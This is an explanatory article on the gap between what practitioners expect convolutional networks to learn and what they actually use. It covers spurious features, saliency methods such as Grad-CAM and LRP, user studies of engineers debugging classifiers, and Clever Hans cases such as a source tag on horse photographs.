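# Closing the gap between how a practitioner expects a convolutional network to work and how it works

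## What is a practitioner's mental model of a CNN, and what do explanation tools show?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that recognises patterns, most often in images. It slides small filters across the image, layer after layer, and then assigns the image to a class such as "dog" or "street". A training procedure sets the filters' values from labelled examples, so practitioners, meaning the engineers and researchers who build, test and maintain such networks, have to find out afterwards what a network has learned. They start with expectations, for example that a dog detector uses the dog in the image. The network does not match those expectations if it uses something else, or if its layers compute something other than what the practitioner supposed. Explainable AI is the field that builds tools for exposing such mismatches. Its best-known tool for images is the saliency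 map, a heatmap over one image that estimates how much each region contributed to the output.

### From pixels to a label

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights. At every position, the network multiplies those weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. For example, sliding a filter with weights −1 and 1 along a row of brightness values 0, 0, 9, 9 gives 0, 9, 0. The response is strong only where dark turns to light, so this filter detects an edge. The grid of responses from one filter is its feature map. The feature maps of one layer are the input channels of the next, so later filters respond to combinations of earlier patterns.

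The eight-layer network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained on 1.3 million photographs is a typical case. Its first layer applies 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, to all three colour channels. Each convolutional layer then sets negative responses to zero, an operation with the name ReLU, and some layers also keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which is pooling. After five such layers the image has become 256 feature maps of 6 by 6 cells. The remaining layers are the classifier: they combine all 9,216 of those numbers into one score $y^c$ for each class $c$, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

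$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_j e^{y^j}}$$

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which for a single image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct label. Training calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

### Why correct labels leave the features open

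The training loss depends only on the probability the network gives the right label. Suppose one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 because of the animal's face, and another gives it 0.9 because of the tennis ball on the lawn. Both have a loss of about 0.105, so they are equally good by that measure.

*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes an engineer who collects images for a dog detector. She makes sure that half of them show a dog, but balls happen to appear more often in the pictures with dogs. The network can then learn to rely on the ball and report a dog when a picture shows only a ball. The ball is a *spurious feature*, meaning an image feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. People have to decide what the label means, because nothing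 in the pixels shows that a ball is not part of "dog". A client who wanted pictures of dogs at play might want the network to use the ball.

Testing a network on held-out images from the same collection does not show which rule it learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A network could therefore classify the images correctly in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new images with the same layout. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been relying on position.

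That network was fully connected, without sliding filters, and Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a CNN would have prevented this particular shortcut. Architecture limits what a network can learn, but it seldom leaves only one possible rule, and networks tend to learn the easier ones. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), reviewing earlier work, reports that deep networks tend to learn easy features instead of the features that make up the object, as long as the easy ones are enough to classify correctly.

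### What the practitioner expects

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a National Academies report, distinguishes this from knowing which steps to take. Someone who has memorised the print command can print files, but someone with a mental model also knows what the system contains and why the command works, and can "run" the model to try out an action before taking it. An engineer who copies a training recipe because it usually works is like someone who has only memorised the print command.

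An engineer can test her mental model of a network by using it to make predictions. If she believes that the network uses the dog, she will predict that cropping out the ball leaves the answer unchanged. If the answer changes, her mental model is wrong somewhere. In *How to Answer Why*, Schrills and Franke (2020) list the ways it can be wrong. It may lack an element that matters (she does not know about the ball), include one that plays no part (she thinks the network uses the ears, and it doesn't), or relate the elements wrongly (she knows about the ball but assumes that it counts only when a dog is present). They argue that counting a person's correct predictions is a poor measure of understanding because it does not show which of these errors caused the incorrect ones. Their paper is a proposal without results. Comparing a mental model with the real mechanism requires a readable account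 of that mechanism, which is a difficulty for anyone working on CNNs. Schrills and Franke suggest avoiding it by using a mock-up AI whose rules the researcher has written.

A practitioner's mental model of a CNN holds two kinds of expectation, and they can fail separately.

One concerns evidence: which parts of the image the answer should depend on. The dog, and not the ball beside it.

The other concerns what the parts of the network compute. Most practitioners expect early layers to respond to edges and later ones to textures, object parts and whole objects. Much of that picture goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, who found corners and colour edges in layer 2 of their network, mesh patterns and text in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and entire keyboards and dogs in layer 5. Practitioners want this kind of knowledge for practical reasons. The six deep-learning researchers who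 helped to design the tool in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) asked to see the role of each neuron for each category of image, because without it a failed training run left them guessing at what was wrong with the design. (Three of the six were also co-authors of the paper, so they were hardly a neutral sample.)

A network can meet the second expectation and fail the first. A ball detector needs edges and curves in its early layers just as a face detector does, so an orderly hierarchy of filters may still detect the wrong object. A network can also rely on the dog while many of its filters duplicate one another. A tool that helps check one expectation may therefore be of little use for the other.

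### Which tool fits which question

An explanation of a network's behavior can be local, accounting for one prediction on one image, or global, describing what the network uses across a class or a whole dataset. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, take this division from the research literature, but the practitioners they interviewed also asked questions that fall in between, such as which features the network uses to tell two particular classes apart.

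| Tool | Question | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which regions of this image contributed to the score for this class? | Local |
| Occlusion test | How does the output change if I cover part of this image? | Local |
| Feature visualisation | Which patterns make this channel respond strongly? | Global, for one channel |
| Concept-based explanation | Which nameable things, such as grass or sky, count for or against this class? | Mostly global |
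| Dataset-level summary | How often does a pattern recur across many images? | Global |

The occlusion test is the easiest to understand because it is an experiment on the input. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball stayed visible. The breed label for this image therefore depended on the dog. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in layer 5 responded to lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel, so a strong response inside the network does not guarantee influence on the answer. One weakness of the method is that the grey square adds something new to the picture, which the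 network may treat as a feature. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that reduces this risk by filling the patch with random pixel values.

Feature visualisation addresses the other expectation, about parts. Zeiler and Fergus took a single response in a feature map, set all the others in that layer to zero, and ran the layers approximately in reverse to produce an image of the pattern that had caused the response. For each map, they showed reconstructions of the nine strongest responses beside the photographs that produced them. The photographs for one map in layer 5 seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to grass in the background. Someone looking only at the photographs would probably have guessed, wrongly, that it was responding to the objects in the foreground.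 Interpreting the reconstructions is still a matter of judgement, and *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) names this as a major limitation, since the inventors of a method are typically the ones who decide what its pictures mean.

Concept-based explanations use words instead of heatmaps. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) gives an example that adds up a score for each class. The score for "golf course" starts at 3.71. Grass adds 2.61, sky 1.85 and a person 1.03, while a building subtracts 1.94, a wall 1.75 and a road 0.87. A photograph with a building, sky, a person and a road, but no grass, scores 3.78 for "golf course". It scores 5.83 for "street", so the explanation implies that the network will answer "street". A practitioner can check such a list against her own idea of a golf course in a few seconds, but the list covers only the concepts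 that somebody thought to include.

Dataset-level summaries show how often a network behaves in a given way. The practitioners whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed usually formed a hypothesis from one image and then tested it on others by hand. Some wanted a statistic instead, such as the share of images with the answer "gila woodpecker" in which the network had used the cactus under the bird. *Shared Interest* (2022) offers something close to this by scoring how much the salient region of each image overlaps with the region a person has marked. The practitioner can then sort and group thousands of images by that score.

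### Grad-CAM worked through

Grad-CAM is the saliency method that comes up most often in work on CNNs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply it to the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that this layer holds the most object-like patterns that still have a location. Let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$ before the softmax and $A^k$ the feature map of channel $k$. Each map first receives a weight:

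$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The derivative is the rate at which the class score would rise if the response in row $i$, column $j$ of the map went up slightly. $Z$ is the number of cells in the map, so the weight is the average of that rate over all positions. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

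Suppose that a photograph has a dog at the top left and a ball at the bottom right, and that the last layer has only two channels. The first responds to the dog and has weight 0.5 for the class "dog". The second responds to the ball and has weight 1. Then

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The ReLU has no negative values to remove. The dog channel responds more strongly, 4 against 3, but each unit of its response adds only half as much to the score, so the heatmap is strongest at the bottom right, where the ball is. On the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map had 14 by 14 cells, which is still coarse for a whole photograph.

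Because of the ReLU, a practitioner can't use the heatmap to find evidence against a class. If a third channel had a response of 2 at the top right and a weight of −1, the sum there would be −2, but the heatmap would show zero, as it does for a region with no influence. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the features that support the class, and found that the maps located objects less well without the ReLU.

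The example shows her that, for this image and at this layer, the responses around the ball make the largest positive contribution to "dog" according to Grad-CAM. This is a good reason to be suspicious, but it does not establish that the network would stop answering "dog" if the ball were gone. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weights $\alpha$ a "partial linearization" of the layers that follow. They describe the effect of small changes, and removing a ball is a large change. In the same paper, Grad-CAM maps agreed only weakly with occlusion maps, which are made by covering parts of the image and measuring the effect. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both put the regions in the same order and 0 that their orders were unrelated. The three older methods in the comparison did worse, at 0.168 to 0.220.

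The heatmap also shows only a location, so the reader has to infer which feature the network used. The bottom-right cell contains both the ball and the grass under it. Covering the ball and running the network again would help to show which of them the network relied on in this photograph, but the engineer would have to search through many photographs to find out whether it generally relies on that feature.

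### From the finding to a repair

Sun and colleagues interviewed five practitioners who had three to eight years of experience in machine learning and used local explanations in their work. They later had 12 engineers try DeepFuse, a prototype for correcting a network through its heatmaps. They concluded from the two studies that a core difficulty for these engineers is reconciling how they think the CNN should work with how it does work. Once a tool has exposed the gap, acting on it is a further difficulty.

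The interviews support the second point less consistently than the paper's wording suggests. Sun and colleagues write that every participant found it hard or infeasible to change a network's behaviour based on such insights, but their table of who supported which finding lists only two of the five for this one. One had tried adding training images to counterbalance a class on which his network failed, but the results were unpromising and he was still looking for other methods. The other had looked at the saliency maps for his network's mistakes, found them "totally unreasonable", and could not tell from them what to change. He wondered whether the architecture was missing something, and his team never fixed many of those failures.

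*iNNspector* (2024), which presents a general debugging system for neural networks, describes the same obstacle for users of explanation methods, who typically cannot trace the errors they find to a fault in the architecture or work out a refinement. A heatmap may highlight a ball in one image, but it does not show whether an engineer should change the training images, the loss, the layers or the weights.

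## How do practitioners search for mismatches, and which do they miss?

Few researchers had looked at how engineers search an image classifier for faults when Balayn and colleagues began their study. They trained a network with deliberately planted faults, gave it to 18 practitioners along with a tool for inspecting it, and observed each of them for an hour. Because they had planted the faults, they could also see which ones the practitioners missed.

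### A bird classifier with planted faults

Balayn and colleagues prepared by conducting 18 interviews. In the formative interviews, practitioners described how they would decide whether a scene-recognition network was ready to use. In the co-creation sessions, they commented on designs for a tool, which the researchers revised after each interview, from rough sketches to detailed screens. None of the practitioners used published automatic debugging methods, so the researchers designed their tool for a manual search.

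The main study had 18 participants, all with experience in machine learning. Six had built at most one computer vision model, five had less than four years of experience with such models, and seven had more. All of them got the same scenario, in which a company wants to help bird lovers identify the birds they see. An intern collected photographs of ten species through Google and used them to retrain a ResNet, a widely used CNN design. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The intern has left, and the participant has to decide whether the company can use the network and, if not, what to improve.

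Balayn and colleagues planted the faults through their choice of photographs. Every training image of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no training image of another species did, but some test images showed the woodpecker without one. The training images of pine grosbeaks showed only the red males, not the yellow females. The monk parakeet was the only green bird.

Some of these faults lead to wrong answers, which Balayn and colleagues call *explicit failures*. An *implicit failure* is a correct answer that rests on the wrong features or on too few of them. They planted both kinds:

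| Feature the network learned | Explicit failure | Implicit failure |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Relies on a cactus and misses gila woodpeckers without one | Recognises hooded mergansers by the water |
| Relevant but incomplete | Relies on red and misses female pine grosbeaks | Recognises monk parakeets by green alone |

The same fault can produce both correct and incorrect labels. A network that relies on cacti to recognize gila woodpeckers labels one correctly on a cactus but may mislabel one on a bare branch. Reliance on water to recognize mergansers is harder to detect. Balayn and colleagues made the test images similar to the training images, with water in both, so the fault did not show up in the accuracy figures.

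The story also included a fault outside the network. The intern's training images came from the Web, but the company's users would take their own pictures, possibly under conditions those images didn't cover.

### What the tool displayed

The tool had several tabs, which participants could use in any order. One showed a confusion matrix, a table with one axis for the true species and the other for the species the network predicted. Cells on the diagonal count correct predictions, and every other cell counts one kind of confusion. Clicking on the cell for grosbeaks misclassified as goldfinches opened four columns of images: correctly classified grosbeaks, correctly classified goldfinches, grosbeaks mistaken for goldfinches, and goldfinches mistaken for grosbeaks. Each image came with a saliency map from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several slightly noisy copies of the image.

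Another tab described the whole network in words. Balayn and colleagues produced these global explanations with their own method, SECA. Crowd workers look at saliency maps for a random sample of test images and write down what they see in the highlighted regions, such as "cactus" or "green". A program then looks for words, and combinations of words, that often go with a particular answer. Each feature gets a set of scores. If the network used the cactus in 20 of 100 images and labeled 5 of those 20 correctly, the cactus has a frequency of 20% and a rate of correct answers of 25%. Another score, typicality, measures how strongly a feature separates one species from the others. "Cactus" would score high and "wing" low, since the network uses wings for every species.

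A heatmap shows only a location, so a worker who describes one as "cactus" cannot tell whether the network used the plant's shape, colour or texture. Only four of the 18 participants questioned whether the global explanations were faithful to the network, and only two asked how the tool computed the saliency maps.

Participants could also query the tool to find, for example, all misclassified images in which the network had used a cactus. None of the participants knew much about birds, so a "wiki" tab listed the features an expert would consider relevant or irrelevant for each species.

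### From a suspicion to a proposed fix

Balayn and colleagues do not publish any single participant's session from beginning to end. They do report what various participants did at each stage, and for the pine grosbeak these pieces combine into a complete search:

1. The participant starts from the confusion matrix and notices that the network often labels pine grosbeaks as American goldfinches.
2. She opens that cell and compares the four columns. The saliency maps highlight the bird, so the background is probably not to blame. The grosbeaks with the right label are red, however, and the ones with the wrong label are yellow. She suspects that the network treats red as the mark of a grosbeak.
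3. She checks the suspicion against the global explanations, which list red as a feature the network uses for pine grosbeaks in general.
4. She looks at the opposite error. The network labelled just one American goldfinch as a pine grosbeak, and the lighting in that photograph gives it a reddish look. This fits her hypothesis. She could not have learned it from the global explanations, which do not cover brightness.
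5. The wiki tab tells her that male grosbeaks are red and females yellow. Red is therefore a relevant feature but an incomplete one, and the likely cause is a training set without enough females.
6. She proposes splitting the species into two classes, male and female, so that the network can learn each appearance separately.

Five participants proposed adding classes in this way. Others suggested changing how the intern had processed the images, because the differences between some species disappear when the resolution is low or the bird is small against a large background. Balayn and colleagues found these proposals more precise than those from their formative interviews.

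But nobody retrained the network, so the study shows only that practitioners can propose a sensible change. Splitting the grosbeaks into two classes would not be enough, because the researchers had created the fault by leaving females out of the training images. Someone would first have to collect photographs of females, and with those in the training set, a single class might work just as well.

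### What the participants found and missed

Participants scored one point for each bug (the cause of a failure) they identified with a relevant correction, and half a point for a well-described bug without one. By this count, they found 3.5 bugs with corrections on average, and some experienced participants found as many as 7. Balayn and colleagues judged that two-thirds of the participants succeeded.

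Participants first explored the network freely, but the researchers then discussed four specific failures with each of them, so the average doesn't measure what practitioners find on their own. Most could reason about a failure once they were looking at it, though some were much faster than others. The participants with little computer vision experience who found at most one bug did not know where to start.

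Without prompting, the participants did not think of implicit failures. They looked at the cells with high error rates in the confusion matrix, and often forgot that the network could classify a species accurately while relying on the wrong feature. Some found an implicit failure by accident when they were comparing the four columns for a visible error and noticed that the saliency maps for correctly labelled images also highlighted something irrelevant. Five participants found implicit failures by reading the list of global explanations without a particular error in mind, and quickly picked out "cactus" and "water" as odd reasons for naming a bird.

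Rare errors were also hard to explain. The network had labelled a single lesser goldfinch as a hairy woodpecker, and only two participants, both experienced, could suggest a plausible cause. The rest pointed out that they had no second example to compare it with. Some of the less experienced participants thought such errors were not worth pursuing. The experienced ones disagreed, saying that an error may be rare only because of how the test images were distributed, and can still do harm.

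Participants also drew wrong conclusions from the explanations. Several assumed that any feature the network had used in a correctly labelled image must be good, and so dismissed the features in the mislabelled images as bad. This reasoning wrongly treats the cactus as a good feature. Some formed a hypothesis from very few images, did not check it, and proposed a correction for a bug that did not exist. One participant decided after a few images that the network had a colour bias for most species. They looked at more species, saw what they expected, and stopped without working out which colours caused problems for which birds or searching for other bugs. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The global explanations could also mislead participants who picked out an interesting feature that occurred in hardly any images.

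The tool offered ways to catch some of these mistakes, but many participants did not use them. Only half tried the queries. Two participants worked out that the network was missing the difference in body colour between gila and hairy woodpeckers, but they never opened the wiki page for the grosbeak and so missed the hint about its two colours. Participants with long experience in computer vision mostly kept to saliency maps, which they already knew.

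Three of the seven most experienced participants found fewer than two bugs. They did not want to debug a network by looking at its features, and one cared only about "unknown unknowns", errors that a network makes with high confidence and that nobody has anticipated. Balayn and colleagues left the three out of their plots because they had a different mental model of debugging from the one behind the tool. The paper does not state whether the average of 3.5 includes them. Their mental model probably was different, but a company that introduced such a tool would have engineers like these on its staff, so any estimate of the tool's usefulness should include their results.

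The study had no comparison group without the tool. Balayn and colleagues argue that a variety of explanations encourages people to check their hypotheses, since most participants in the formative interviews had skipped that step. The comparison is weak because the network in those interviews was hypothetical, so practitioners could not run it to check their hypotheses.

### What engineers check first

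In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) gave 18 practitioners from 17 organisations another scenario in which an intern had left behind a network. This one recognised rooms, as part of an aid for blind people. The researchers showed the practitioners its accuracy, a confusion matrix and example photographs with the network's answers, and asked how they would normally proceed. The researchers had planted problems in the material. For example, the training photographs were professional pictures of elegant rooms, while the users would photograph ordinary homes with simple cameras.

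The interviews suggest why some experts found so little use for the bird tool. Experienced engineers first tried different architectures and training settings and checked how many images each class had. They turned to the content of the images only when these steps did not help. "Looking at the images is the last step," one of them said. He could guess without any pictures that a network would confuse kitchens with dining rooms, because the two share furniture. Less experienced participants often went to the data first because they did not know how to improve the network itself. Some wrongly assumed that better data could correct every failure.

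Working by elimination makes sense when training has gone badly, since a poorly trained network may have no stable features to inspect. But it is a slow way to find a fault like the cactus, where the cause is in the photographs. An engineer could try several architectures, all of which learn the same shortcut, before looking at a single image.

Most of the debugging was *reactive*, meaning it began with a visible error. In *proactive* debugging, the engineer looks for problems before any error appears. About three-quarters of the participants with medium or long experience discussed proactive debugging only when the interviewers prompted them, although the contrast between elegant rooms and ordinary homes was an obvious reason to look for problems. Only two participants, both experienced, worried about natural changes in the images, such as poor light.

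Of the 18 practitioners, 17 talked about problems with the network's features at some point, but they disagreed about how much these problems matter. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." A few never dealt with features separately. They argued that an odd feature is acceptable as long as the answers are right, and that testing on new images from the place of use would reveal the harmful ones. This argument holds if such images are available, because a network that relies on the cactus will make visible errors on them. But Balayn and colleagues point out that contracts or privacy rules may prevent a team from collecting these images, which leaves the engineer with only the original test set, and that set may have the same fault.

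Most participants acted on a hypothesis without testing it first. They changed the data or the settings, retrained, and checked whether the network had improved. Only three described another kind of test. One said that if he noticed the images had white in common, he would cover everything that was not white and run the network again. If the probability of "kitchen" went up, the network was probably relying on white surfaces and needed more training photographs of kitchens in other colours. This test takes a few runs of the existing network, while retraining can take hours or days. Retraining is also less conclusive. If accuracy rises after the engineer adds 500 photographs of coloured kitchens, the cause may be the colours or just the larger number of photographs.

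Saliency maps were almost the only explanation tool that anyone mentioned, and people used them for very different purposes. Some looked for the objects that had led to an error. Experienced engineers also judged the general shape of the maps, and one took very small highlighted areas as a sign of overfitting, where a network learns its training images too closely to do well on new ones. This rule of thumb came from experience, and the researchers did not test it. Others used the maps for a last check before release or to show clients why the network worked.

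One experienced participant doubted that practitioners could compare a saliency map with their expectations for every class. He expected the network to recognize a bathroom by the bath and a dining room by the table, but a kitchen can also contain a table. For kitchens, he had no clear expectation to compare with the map.

### Too many images, and no way to tell a pattern from noise

Three of the five engineers whom Sun and colleagues interviewed for their first study described searching through saliency maps as exhausting. One, who built a detector for fake receipts, wanted to see the map for every image, but writing the code to lay them out took effort, and viewing them all was no longer feasible with larger datasets. He usually looked only at the images in a category with poor results, or at even fewer. Another worked on a classifier with more than 4,000 classes and could consider only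 a few major ones. A third said that his group had built its own web page for uploading images and discussing the maps.

These shortcuts make implicit failures even harder to find. An implicit failure can appear only in the maps for correct answers, and an engineer who has time only for the errors never sees those maps. The engineer from the group with the web page knew this and felt uneasy about ignoring the accurate cases, but he found them very difficult to check.

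Four of the five had a different problem. When they found a suspicious map, they could not tell whether it was part of a pattern. One compared judging a network by such maps to "cherry picking", because a few examples don't justify saying that the same thing will happen again. Another wanted a measure of how much the suspicious cases mattered across the whole dataset.

Suppose an engineer picks five images of a class at random and finds that the heatmap highlights the background in three of them. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such images in the whole class runs from about 15% to 95%, so the problem could affect a small minority of the class or nearly all of it. With 60 out of 100 images, the interval narrows to between about 50% and 70%. Both intervals assume that she picks the images at random. If she picks them from among the network's errors, she can't draw reliable conclusions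 about the class as a whole.

One of the two engineers who had been unable to act on their findings described his "dream tool", a drawing program in which he would mark the features the network had missed and then use the marks to retrain it. Sun and colleagues built DeepFuse around a similar idea. But one interviewee would probably not use such a tool if it took more effort than he already spent on diagnosis. Another would care less about better heatmaps if accuracy did not also improve.

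More recent interviews suggest that engineers still guess at the causes of errors. Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven computer vision engineers at a technology company before designing *VibE*, a tool for analysing errors. The engineers had 4 to 11 years of experience and worked on face reconstruction, object detection and segmentation (assigning every pixel to a category). All seven looked for the cause of errors by examining one bad result or a group of them. They then formed a hypothesis but seldom tested it, and often went straight to changing the network, the data or how they measured success.

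One engineer examined a food detector that located burgers poorly. All the low-scoring burger images also showed other foods, such as bread and side dishes like fries, so the engineer could not tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the low scores. To see when the score recovered, the engineer needed images of burgers with fries but no bread, burgers with bread but no fries, and burgers alone. More images like the low-scoring ones would not have helped.

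The engineers often guessed that errors came from too little data or too little variety in it. Acting on that guess may mean asking other teams to collect or annotate images, which takes considerable time and may not help. The experts in the 2023 interviews left the images until last, whereas these engineers gave data a central role. The difference may come from their company, their tasks or the interviewers' questions, and seven people are too few to tell which. Like the bird study's participants, however, the engineers never inspect correct answers that the network reaches for bad reasons, because they start from overall performance figures, go on to the images that the network handles badly, and only then look for reasons.

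### How common are these habits?

Studies of this size are good for discovering that a habit exists. If one practitioner in ten has a certain habit, a random sample of 18 has an 85% chance of including at least one of them. With five interviews the chance is 41%, so Sun and colleagues could easily have missed difficulties that many engineers have.

The studies are much less reliable for estimating how common a habit is. For a habit found in 12 of 18 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 87%. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because none of the samples was random. Balayn and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, professional social networks and earlier participants. Sun and colleagues specifically sought engineers who used local explanations. All five were enthusiastic about saliency maps, but engineers in general may not be. Comparisons within a study,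 such as between experienced and inexperienced participants, use groups of only four to seven people.

Agreement between studies is therefore stronger evidence than the numbers in any one of them. Two groups of researchers, who spoke to people at different kinds of organisations, found that engineers rarely test a hypothesis before acting on it. The two studies by Balayn and colleagues are less independent than they look. The formative interviews for the bird study and the interviews in *Faulty or Ready?* both numbered 18 and used the same kind of scene-recognition task, so some of the participants may be the same.

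In 2023 hardly anyone used the tools that researchers had published, mostly because they did not know about them, but this may have changed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies across many kinds of AI, finds that practitioners have since taken up such toolkits in their daily work. It also finds that they increasingly adapt explanation methods to their own purposes, including SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to an output.

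Other recent work is less encouraging. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) surveyed software developers and found that their need for explanation tools had grown but that existing tools still fell short. Many practitioners interviewed for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) still relied on manual inspection. One had written scripts that recorded the details of every failure in a table. Another knew about the available tools but preferred to ask ChatGPT to write code for each investigation. These three sources are not specifically about image classifiers, so they don't show whether engineers who build CNNs now check the reasons behind correct answers more often than the participants in the bird study did.

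## What unexpected evidence have explanation tools found networks using?

Engineers seldom check why a classifier's answers are correct, but researchers who do have repeatedly found classifiers that were right for odd reasons. They call this the *Clever Hans* effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review, lists backgrounds, watermarks, hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the features involved. Watermarks have nothing to do with the object in the picture, but backgrounds often belong to the scene because people photograph certain things in certain places. Hospital identifiers and scanner properties come from how the data was collected.

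### A source tag on photographs of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a CNN, pretrained on ImageNet, that they trained further on PASCAL VOC photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design without learned filters. It describes small patches of the image using a fixed procedure, summarises those descriptions for the whole image and for seven parts of it, and passes the summaries to a linear classifier.

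The CNN and the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the horse photographs above the others. A practitioner who saw only these figures would expect both classifiers to rely on the horse.

To check, the researchers made heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The method starts from the class score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a part of it. In its basic form, a neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes it down to the neurons $i$ below in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

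$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 6, and the two neurons below it contributed 2 and 1 to its response, those two receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at each layer, so the pixel values add up to the class score.

The CNN's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was strongest in the lower left corner, where the photograph had a tag naming its source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which researchers hadn't noticed despite using the collection as a benchmark for years.

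Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag made practically no difference to the CNN.

The fault in the horse case was in a Fisher vector classifier, and the CNN in the same experiment did not have it. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The Fisher vector classifier has separate inputs for separate parts of the image, so it can easily give weight to one corner. The CNN had also been pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses, before training on PASCAL VOC. If pretraining matters more, a CNN trained only on PASCAL VOC might well have learned to use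 the tag too.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Finding the tag took an expert who examined heatmaps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues then designed a method, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, that sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups, so that a person only has to look at a few examples from each. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of the class.
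2. Shrink each heatmap to the same small size. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most. For $n$ images, they linked each one to its $\log n$ nearest neighbours.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links.
5. Assign the heatmaps to groups and show them to a person, who works out what each group has in common.

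The fourth step is the least obvious. Let $W$ be the table of links, with a 1 where two heatmaps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links. The matrix in question is the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$. Suppose there are four heatmaps, with the first linked to the second and the third to the fourth:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

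Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The number of zeros is the number of completely separate groups, here two. Real groups usually have some links between them. With a weak link of 0.1 between the second and third heatmaps, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one of them is exactly zero now, but the jump after the second still indicates two groups. This jump is the *eigengap*. (For their results, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.)

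For the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps of horse photographs, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and the fourth. The researchers identified four groups of heatmaps, which highlighted a horse and rider, a source tag on upright photographs, a source tag on wide photographs, and hurdles or other surroundings of a riding competition. The CNN's heatmaps formed a single group. The photographs themselves also formed a single group, so clustering them without the heatmaps would not have exposed the tag.

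The tag appeared in two groups because SpRAy compares where the relevance lies, and the tag lies in a different place on upright and wide photographs. SpRAy could therefore have trouble with a tag that turned up anywhere in the image. An eigengap also doesn't prove a fault, since in one of the four groups the network relied on the evidence a practitioner would want it to use.

Without heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues could easily have concluded that the CNN relied on hurdles. When they divided the test photographs by whether a hurdle was present, the CNN's performance seemed to depend on the hurdle. But the heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and its rider. Photographs with hurdles usually show the horse from the front in mid-jump, so the CNN was probably responding to that pose.

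SpRAy did catch the CNN using an unwanted cue for another class, aeroplanes, which it recognised partly by the padding at the edges of the image. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by hand. Comparing the eigenvalues of every class by eye is too slow for collections with many more classes than PASCAL VOC, so *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) ranks the classes by how cleanly their groups separate, which lets a person start with the most suspicious ones.

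### Hands in the tench class

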